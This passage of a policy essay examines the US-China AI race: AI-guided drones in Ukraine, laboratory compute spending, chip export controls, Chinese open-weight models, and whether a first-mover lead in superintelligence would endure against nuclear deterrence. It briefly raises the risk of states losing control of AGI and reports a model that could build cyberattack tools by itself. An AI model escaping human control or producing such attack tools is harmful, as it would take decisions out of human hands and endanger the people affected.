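AI guidance spread quickly too. A Slovak volunteer who flew drones in Ukraine until early 2025 came home disillusioned, largely because jamming defeated so many of his drones. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI has since mostly solved this problem. Ukraine fitted AI guidance to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. From spring 2026, the longer-range drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. One of these drones is the Hornet, made by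 the American company Perennial Autonomy. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance. That is as many as the total number of AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine's first purchases in 2024.

Drones now cause most casualties, whereas artillery caused about 80% early in the war. President Zelenskyy said that drones killed or severely wounded about 34,000 Russian troops in March 2026, or 96% of Russia's losses, while artillery and everything else accounted for 1,363 (Euromaidan Press, *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*). In September, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones carried out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).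 Both figures come from the Ukrainian side and cover drones with and without AI, so they are better evidence for the value of cheap weapons in large numbers than for the value of AI.

Ukraine is also using more ground robots. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that they completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and over 30,000 in October, including supply runs and evacuations of the wounded.

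Russia has similar weapons. On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones, and some of its designs can find, choose and attack a target without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of that week. The 2025 CSIS report had found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. But neither side has won the war with these drones. Mass deployment has kept Ukraine in the fight against a larger army, which matters greatly to a state that fears conquest, but an opponent that deploys at the same pace can cancel much of the advantage.

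The war in Ukraine also bears on a dispute about how quickly armed forces can adopt AI. Anthropic's *2028* paper claimed that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied in May 2026 that armed forces take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, and that people had exaggerated the role of AI in drones. In Ukraine, AI terminal guidance went from a first small order to routine use in about two years, in an army that was fighting for survival. That is far slower than weeks but much faster than electrification, though terminal guidance is one narrow use of AI and Ding's theory is about the transformation of a whole military. Adoption at that pace would matter in a long war, but a state that waited until war began would be starting too late.

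### What the United States and China are buying

The Pentagon is also reorganising in response to cheap drones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to name its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Its mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons that cost more than the drones.

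Congress has not yet authorised the new command. If it does not, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Each service will create its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had already ordered the appointment in July of a manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to top leadership. American troops have taken the Hornet to NATO exercises in Eastern Europe, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

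The United States has not necessarily chosen deployment over a push for superintelligence. Private investors pay for most frontier AI there, so the Pentagon can buy drones without taking money from the laboratories. Segal puts private American investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, about three times what Ukraine budgeted for 9 million drones. A government that had to fund both would face a harder choice.

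China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) discloses less about its purchases. Anthropic's example of the PLA using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles suggests that the PLA wants similar weapons. Segal says AI has reached the PLA faster because of a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving civilian technology into the armed forces. Ding disagrees, citing his own research, which found that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between the military and industry. If Ding is right, China's factories may be a better guide to what it could field in a long war than to what the PLA has now.

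### Small models and frontier models

The drones in Ukraine do not need frontier AI. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, often starting from free, open-source software, so that the models can run on cheap chips inside the drones. Engineers can retrain these small models quickly when Russian camouflage changes.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 components that support AI in captured Russian systems and found that they were mostly commercial electronics. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and less than 9% came from China. Export controls on the most advanced AI chips would therefore do little to stop weapons of this kind.

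Other military jobs need larger models. Planning an operation involves reading and writing a lot of text, and American forces reportedly used a general-purpose Claude model, though an old one, for this in Iran. Coordinating a swarm is harder than guiding a single drone. In 2025 Ukrainian swarms were still small experiments, and CSIS thought that drones able to decide and adapt together would require substantial advances in AI. Finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software probably gains the most from a frontier model, because the defender will already have used older models to find and fix the easier ones.

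The chips that steer drones are no use for training frontier models, so a state can build millions of drones and give up very little of the compute it needs for superintelligence. It does have to divert engineers, money and factory space. AI systems that do office work or research compete much more with training for chips, because they run in the same data centres that train new models.

### Factories, power and minerals

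Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but every drone needs its own motor, battery and frame. UNITED24 Media counts about 500 manufacturers of drones and related systems in Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that the ability to design, make and adapt unmanned systems quickly has become a "core determinant of battlefield effectiveness".

A large stockpile of drones can quickly become outdated. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that software for recognising targets needs constant updates from the battlefield. Drones bought in 2024 might be nearly useless against the jamming of 2026. A government preparing for war should therefore care at least as much about how fast its factories can change a design as about how many drones it has stored.

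A country also needs to control its supplies. China banned the sale of key drone and electronic components to Ukraine, which had to adapt. Drone motors use magnets made with rare-earth metals, most of which China refines. Dependence on an ally can be just as dangerous. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, a military satellite service from the American company SpaceX, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska notes that after three days, every mission relying on the service had reportedly failed.

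China is strong in most of these resources. Graylin writes that it accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The United States leads in compute, with about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, against 15% for China, according to Segal. Chatham House, a London think tank, distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI and to find uses for it, and expects China and smaller countries to be better placed in the last two.

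These differences can support either strategy, depending on which country is choosing. If the contest is about who can build the most drones and robots, China has the advantage, which gives the United States a reason to seek one in software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued along these lines in January 2025, saying that if the two countries had equally good AI, China's larger industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. Ding disputes that China would make better use of equal AI, but if Amodei is right, China's manufacturing strength gives the United States a reason to race and China a reason not to.

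### Could superintelligence overtake all this?

The main argument against wide deployment is that superintelligence would make today's drones and factories obsolete, so a state that spent the late 2020s buying drones would soon be left with outdated weapons. Superintelligence might design far better weapons, as Aschenbrenner expected, and then robots to build them. Segal also accepts that a laboratory with superintelligence could create "new and exotic weapons".

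A state with superintelligence would still have to build what it designed. If its rival can make eight times as many robots and weapons a year, the state must double its output three times to catch up, even if the rival's output doesn't grow. That takes three years if robot factories let the state double its output every year, or nine months if they let it double every three months. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio of the rival's output to the state's. Nobody knows how quickly superintelligence could expand a country's industry, and people who disagree about wide deployment often guess differently about this doubling time. New mines and power stations now take years to build, which suggests a slow start, but a superintelligence might find ways to manage with fewer of them.

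A government that expects superintelligence still has a reason to build drones, as long as it can get the software. The first improvements might well be software for weapons that already exist, much as Ukrainian companies add AI modules to ordinary drones. A state with millions of drones in service could then benefit from a breakthrough within weeks, while one with few would have to build them first. Better designs could still make up for smaller numbers, as they did for the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.

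Graylin adds that a new weapon needs testing, and that the leader's advantage might disappear within weeks or months unless it were willing to use an untested system in an all-out first strike. This argument assumes that the rival is close behind.

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays, because they need no new factories and can reach targets that are already online. Wide deployment could also make a state more vulnerable to them, since every hospital, factory and power station that depends on AI gives an attacker another target. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in its own software, the results were worrying, but many of its systems proved fairly well protected. However, Mozilla had access to the model before an attacker used it, and a state that came second to superintelligence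 might not have that advantage.

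## What are the United States and China actually doing?

American companies are building enough computing capacity to both pursue superintelligence and serve paying customers. Chinese companies have far less, and their government talks mostly about applying AI. It is harder to tell whether China would choose the same course if it had more chips.

### American spending

Five American companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By comparison, the US government is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

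| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | up to $88 billion |

The money buys data centres, AI chips and other infrastructure. These budgets cover whole companies, so they include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as SpaceX's spending on rockets.

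In April, Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on China that the first four companies would spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. By the end of October, their plans had grown to $740 billion.

All of the five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Some are now borrowing or raising money to cover the difference, which gives investors some influence over how fast the United States moves. On 30 October, a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel and worries about AI spending helped wipe more than $1 trillion off the value of Nasdaq 100 companies. Even so, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

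The laboratories that train the leading models rent much of this hardware. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has made multi-year commitments, but published totals differ. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) bases its figure on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion.

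### Research or customers?

Capital spending does not show which strategy a company is following, but the laboratories' own accounts are more informative. According to press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI assumed covered all compute for research and development. Anthropic also had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost about $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI treated as inference. On these figures, Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on future models and 40% on running existing ones.

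Only a minority of research compute goes into the final training run that produces a finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the rest goes into experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that companies never release. The paper draws on the accounts of two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their finances when they went public in January 2026. A government judging a rival's progress by counting its big training runs would therefore miss most of the effort.

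Z.ai, one of these Chinese laboratories, is more focused on research than Anthropic is. The investor service Longport, summarising Epoch AI's data, reports that 58% of Z.ai's spending went on compute for developing models. It also reports that all compute, for research and for customers, made up between 57% and 70% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Inference can therefore have taken no more than 12% of Z.ai's spending, so at least four-fifths of its compute budget went on development. This does not fit a simple division of research to American laboratories and deployment to Chinese ones. But Z.ai is a small company that lets others download its models, so much of the inference happens on hardware that other people pay for.

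Commercial pressure pushes American laboratories both to serve customers and to invest in research. Customers want more than the laboratories can supply, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Each chip that serves those customers brings in money now, but a laboratory that neglects research may soon have an outdated product. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, business competition is driving Anthropic towards something very like a concentrated push, and would do so even if China had no AI industry.

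Hardware is also changing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. That lowers the cost of deployment and of running a large AI research workforce in-house.

The United States is nevertheless far from committing all its resources to AI development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. A government that wanted a crash programme could therefore get much more compute by taking it from other users, but this would displace whatever those users were doing with it.

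### China's "AI Plus" policy

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and society by 2035. Chan describes the initiative as an effort to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

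These targets are ambitious but loosely defined. A phone with an AI assistant might count as an AI device even if its owner gets no more work done, so China could meet the targets without the productivity gains that matter in Ding's theory of rising powers. The targets still show officials what Beijing wants, and none requires a model to reach a particular level of intelligence.

Chinese policymakers are especially keen on robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world, where China's factories and supply chains are an advantage. Chan notes that the Chinese robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators control robots to produce training data. This kind of AI is also a key target of a new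 $138 billion national venture capital fund, which will invest in other technologies too.

Chinese companies spend much less on AI than American companies do. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon's capital budget for 2026 is about twelve times that annual figure. The comparison is rough because Amazon's budget covers everything it builds, not just AI, but a more careful comparison would still leave a large gap.

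State support makes up for some of the difference. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, says that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The committees' Republican chairmen want tougher policies towards China and have an interest in making this support look large. Still, this kind of support lets a developer sell below cost for longer than most private investors would tolerate.

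### What chip controls have done

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips in two stages. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. In October 2022 and 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

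Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers have to use older equipment and print each layer of fine circuitry in several passes. Every extra pass adds cost and another chance for a defect, so fewer of the finished chips work. Chan considers this the main near-term limit on China's supply of AI chips.

Leaders at Chinese laboratories have said openly that the chip shortage hurts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote enormous amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. Lin's complaint is a clear example of the choice between research and deployment. A team short of chips has to serve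 waiting customers first and can use only the remaining compute for research.

Chinese laboratories have responded partly by getting more out of each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The laboratories also store a model's numbers less precisely, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run but can reduce its quality. American companies use both techniques, but Chan argues that Chinese laboratories have relied on them more, largely out of necessity.

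Another response is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large campaigns to collect their models' answers through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. Chan disagrees, arguing that distillation can improve a model only so far and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese laboratories' published work. Both agree that distillation happens but differ over how well China would do without it. Finding out would require American companies to block it successfully for a long period.

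China is also replacing the chips it can't buy. Before 2023 the American company Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers had 41%, about half of it Huawei's. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds together into a single system that uses more electricity than Nvidia's chips would for the same work. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, while American developers complain that they can't get enough power for their data centres.

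Chan concludes that the controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the medium and long term, because they frightened Chinese leaders into trying to make the whole supply chain domestic. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS, a Washington think tank, argue in *Sharper* (2026) for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which would restrict what China can produce for years. The two views can be partly reconciled, because the value of the controls depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. A short delay may be all the United States needs if superintelligence is two years away, but if it is fifteen years away, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American technology could be a serious drawback.

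American policy has also moved in the opposite direction. President Trump kept a promise to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Egan and James Sanders, also writing for CNAS, warned that such sales threaten one of the main advantages American AI has over China's. The decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that superintelligence is near and that whoever reaches it first will dominate the world.

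### Are they in the same race?

Chan's main claim to Congress was that the two countries are running different races. In this account, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and do not aim for AGI, while Chinese companies as a whole concentrate on efficiency, adoption and physical uses. CNAS likewise calls the two countries' strategies "dramatically different".

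Chinese policy and spending fit this description fairly well. Chan says the closest thing China has to a Manhattan Project is its drive to become self-sufficient in chips. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably pool its scarce AI chips in one or two laboratories, but Alibaba's complaint suggests that in January 2026 it was using most of its chips to serve customers.

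Several Chinese companies, however, say they want to build AGI, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Chan. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence able to improve itself. Companies say such things partly to attract staff and investors. But the accounts of Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, show that at least one company devotes most of its compute to pursuing AGI, and in some fields the results are close to the frontier. The House committees cite a September 2026 report by an American developer, which found that Z.ai's newest downloadable model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

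Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, but it is unclear which matters more. A company without the chips or money for the largest training runs will naturally say that other things are more important. If the shortage is the main reason, China's strategy will become more like America's as it produces more chips. If government priorities are the main reason, China will use the extra chips to run AI in places like hospitals and factories.

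For now, it is likely that the Chinese government is running a different race, while China's leading laboratories are in much the same race as their American competitors, with far less money. That could change without any announcement. If a model that DeepSeek or Alibaba had trained for commercial reasons began to automate AI research, the government could take over an effort it had not planned.

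### Chinese models in American companies

Most leading American models are closed, meaning customers pay to use them and the weights (the numbers that training produces) stay on the developer's servers. Many Chinese developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run these open-weight models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family.

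The House committees spent seven months investigating how this has reached American business. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) sets out what three companies told them:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.
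- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the model underneath.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees found companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The committees acknowledge that no American open-weight model offers the same performance at the price. American laboratories have less reason to make one because they earn money by selling access to their models.

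The chairmen compare this to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through small American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The evidence from the companies only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost at once. The models that Airbnb and DoorDash use run on hardware in the United States, so ordinary use does not send the companies' data to the developers. A Chinese company also cannot switch off a model that somebody has already downloaded. The committees' argument about tracing is stronger. Models are harder to find than radios on masts because companies can rename them, modify them and build them into other products, as Anysphere did.

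If American users depend on Chinese models, they depend mostly on future versions. The House committees say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American users would keep the models they already had but fall behind as newer ones came out.

Open weights suit a country that is short of chips. When Airbnb runs Qwen, American servers do the inference, so Alibaba's technology spreads without using Alibaba's compute. Releasing open weights also gains China influence and a large community of developers, but it brings in less money. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and Chan notes that American companies earn far more directly from their models. American laboratories can spend that revenue on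 the next training run.

The committees' twelve recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a list of the models inside each software product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The open-weight programme would move the United States somewhat closer to China's strategy, because its purpose would be to get adequate models into wide use at low cost.

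### Who decides when a model comes out?

Private companies decide how much the United States spends on AI and what they train. In 2026 the government began to influence what they release. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House planned an executive order on advanced models.

The first version of President Trump's order would have given the government 90 days to test the cybersecurity of frontier models. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump scrapped that plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he delayed the order because he did not want to threaten America's lead. The final order, of 2 June, cut the testing period to 30 days and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

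Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, sending a letter that told the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration blamed the company. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that Anthropic's response to concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust.

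The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Cody thinks the controls were hard to sustain while similar abilities remained available elsewhere.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A Harvard Law Review blog essay questions whether access to a model fits that rule, since the outputs do not exist until somebody asks for them. The government could have tried to list model weights as a controlled item, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created that category.

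OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. The administration approved a broad release in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that these steps amount to licensing that no law authorizes. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to letting a president who punishes opponents apply secret rules. The government reportedly settled its "voluntary framework" in August without publishing it. As of October, it was still unclear which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

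This power mainly affects deployment. A laboratory that can't release a model can usually still train the next one, and can use its current model for research. A licensing system might therefore widen the gap between what laboratories have and what everyone else uses, and move the country towards a concentrated push without anyone choosing one. The June letter was an exception because it covered foreign staff, so it could have slowed Anthropic's research if it had lasted.

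It also gave foreign customers a reason to seek other suppliers. Axios concluded that they should not rely on American AI in the long term. A company in Brazil or India that used Fable 5 lost access overnight, while one that had downloaded Qwen would have been unaffected.

### Who gains from the idea of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of a race causes much of the harm people fear from China. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* disputes the idea that the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence, because it finds little evidence that China is racing. He argues that American technology companies have promoted the story because it helps them win government support and resist regulation. The story could also become true if American leaders act on it and Chinese leaders respond.

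The executive order of June 2026 is good evidence for part of this. Companies that stood to gain from a shorter review cited competition with China to argue for one, and the president cut the review by two-thirds. The companies had good reason to make this argument whether or not it was correct. It could have been correct, since a 90-day wait matters when the two countries' best models are months apart.

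Officials also seem to believe in the danger, though their statements prove little by themselves because politicians gain from sounding tough on China. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Senator Jim Banks said the United States must not lose to its "biggest adversary", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports all three statements.

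Their actions are better evidence, especially when they cost American companies money. Chip controls helped take much of the Chinese market from Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies. The order against Anthropic withdrew two of America's most advanced models. The industry would probably not have wanted either measure if it had invented the threat for its own benefit. The H200 sales show that this concern has limits, and that officials will sometimes give up part of the American lead for revenue.

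Officials and companies also mean different things by "race". Banks spoke of an economic race, a security race and a moral race, none of which has to end with superintelligence. A person can fear Chinese hacking, or Chinese models in American software, without thinking that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. Daniel Remler of CNAS would have the government measure how dangerous China's systems are instead of comparing them with American ones, because a model that can attack a power grid is a threat even if an American model is better.

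Chips are the one area where the United States and China are plainly racing, and American policy helped start the race. The United States restricted exports to protect its own security. Chan says this sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency a priority, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. Each new Chinese factory then gives Washington another reason to tighten the controls. This is Jervis's security dilemma, and it could begin without either government aiming for superintelligence.

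## Would arriving first give a lasting advantage?

The argument for racing depends on the assumption that the first state to reach superintelligence could turn it into power before its rival caught up. But that state might find few decisive uses for the best AI in the world, or its rival might have a similar system within months.

### From AGI to power

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, examines how AGI might shift power between the United States and China. He assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, and calls his method "informed speculation" because there are no past cases to study. He describes five ways this shift could happen: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political side effects.

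Faster growth could let a state produce more of everything, including weapons, but it gives the state a commanding position only if its rival stays behind for years. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought growth might reach tens of percent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than its rivals' within a decade. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and AGI lets one grow at 20% a year while the other grows at 3%. After ten years the first economy is 4.6 times as large. But if the second country gets AGI six months after the first and then grows just as fast, the first economy stays only about 8% larger.

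Influence over information depends more on who has the most users than on who reaches AGI first. If people in a hundred countries rely on one country's AI for news and advice, its government may be able to affect what they believe. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) writes that Chinese regulations already require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel thinks cheap Chinese models could win more users worldwide than slightly better American ones. In that case, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose influence.

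Advocates of racing care most about new military capabilities, which are also the mechanism where nuclear weapons matter. The last two mechanisms could leave the leader worse off. A state that loses control of its AGI may harm itself before anyone else. Even if it keeps control, AGI might put many people out of work and divide the country. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion these effects and preserve social cohesion.

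Stokes mainly cautions that a state would not gain power from AGI automatically. The system has to do specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. If an hour of an AGI's engineering costs $200 in computing and a human engineer charges $100, the AGI is useful only where engineers are scarce. In some cases, Stokes writes, converting AGI into power "could prove unworkable". He adds that AGI may not arrive at one observable moment, so a state might not know it had come first.

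The political scientist James Fearon explains that factories are only part of the delay between a good idea and military power. If an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, an army would still have to make thousands of decisions about training, supply and command. The people making these decisions have different goals and information, so a better design cannot settle their disagreements. A state could avoid some of the delay by handing the decisions to AI, but that would increase its risk of losing control.

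### Would nuclear deterrence still hold?

Aschenbrenner expected advanced AI to find hidden submarines and produce "impenetrable missile defense", which would leave a nuclear-armed rival unable to retaliate. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that this is unlikely, using a definition of AGI broad enough to include superintelligence.

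Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. To escape such deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the weapons its enemy could use to retaliate, or an almost perfect defence.

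A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, at least one submarine survives roughly 10% of the time, and one submarine can destroy several cities. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack, so leaders would have to trust an untested estimate.

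The chances might not be independent, however, because a breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once. In that case, Fearon suggests, a state could add decoys or move submarines into large lakes that enemy anti-submarine forces cannot reach, such as Lake Superior or China's Qinghai Lake. He cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

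An attacker could instead hack the systems that command the weapons. Fearon thinks this would usually disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also disconnect its critical systems from outside networks and have its forces check orders against printed tables of random codes.

Missile defence is harder still, in Fearon's view, because the attacker can choose another way to attack. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defence's sensors. If no missile could get through, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

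Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals and presidents. He also objects to arguments that grant AGI whatever power would defeat the latest countermeasure, since no policy could survive them. That is fair, but many of his countermeasures take time. If a six-month lead brought decades of military progress, the defender might not have time to build new delivery systems. It could still prepare decoys, hidden weapons and isolated command systems before its rival got AGI, because none of these requires AGI. Deterrence is therefore most likely to hold if the state that expects to come second starts preparing early.

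Even if deterrence holds, the leader could gain a military advantage, though one far short of the world domination that Bostrom described. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the territory can win even if its army is weaker.

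### How far behind is China?

In July 2026 the best measured Chinese model was about six months behind American models in overall capability, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, a gap of about four months.

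These results are slightly better for China than the longer record. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

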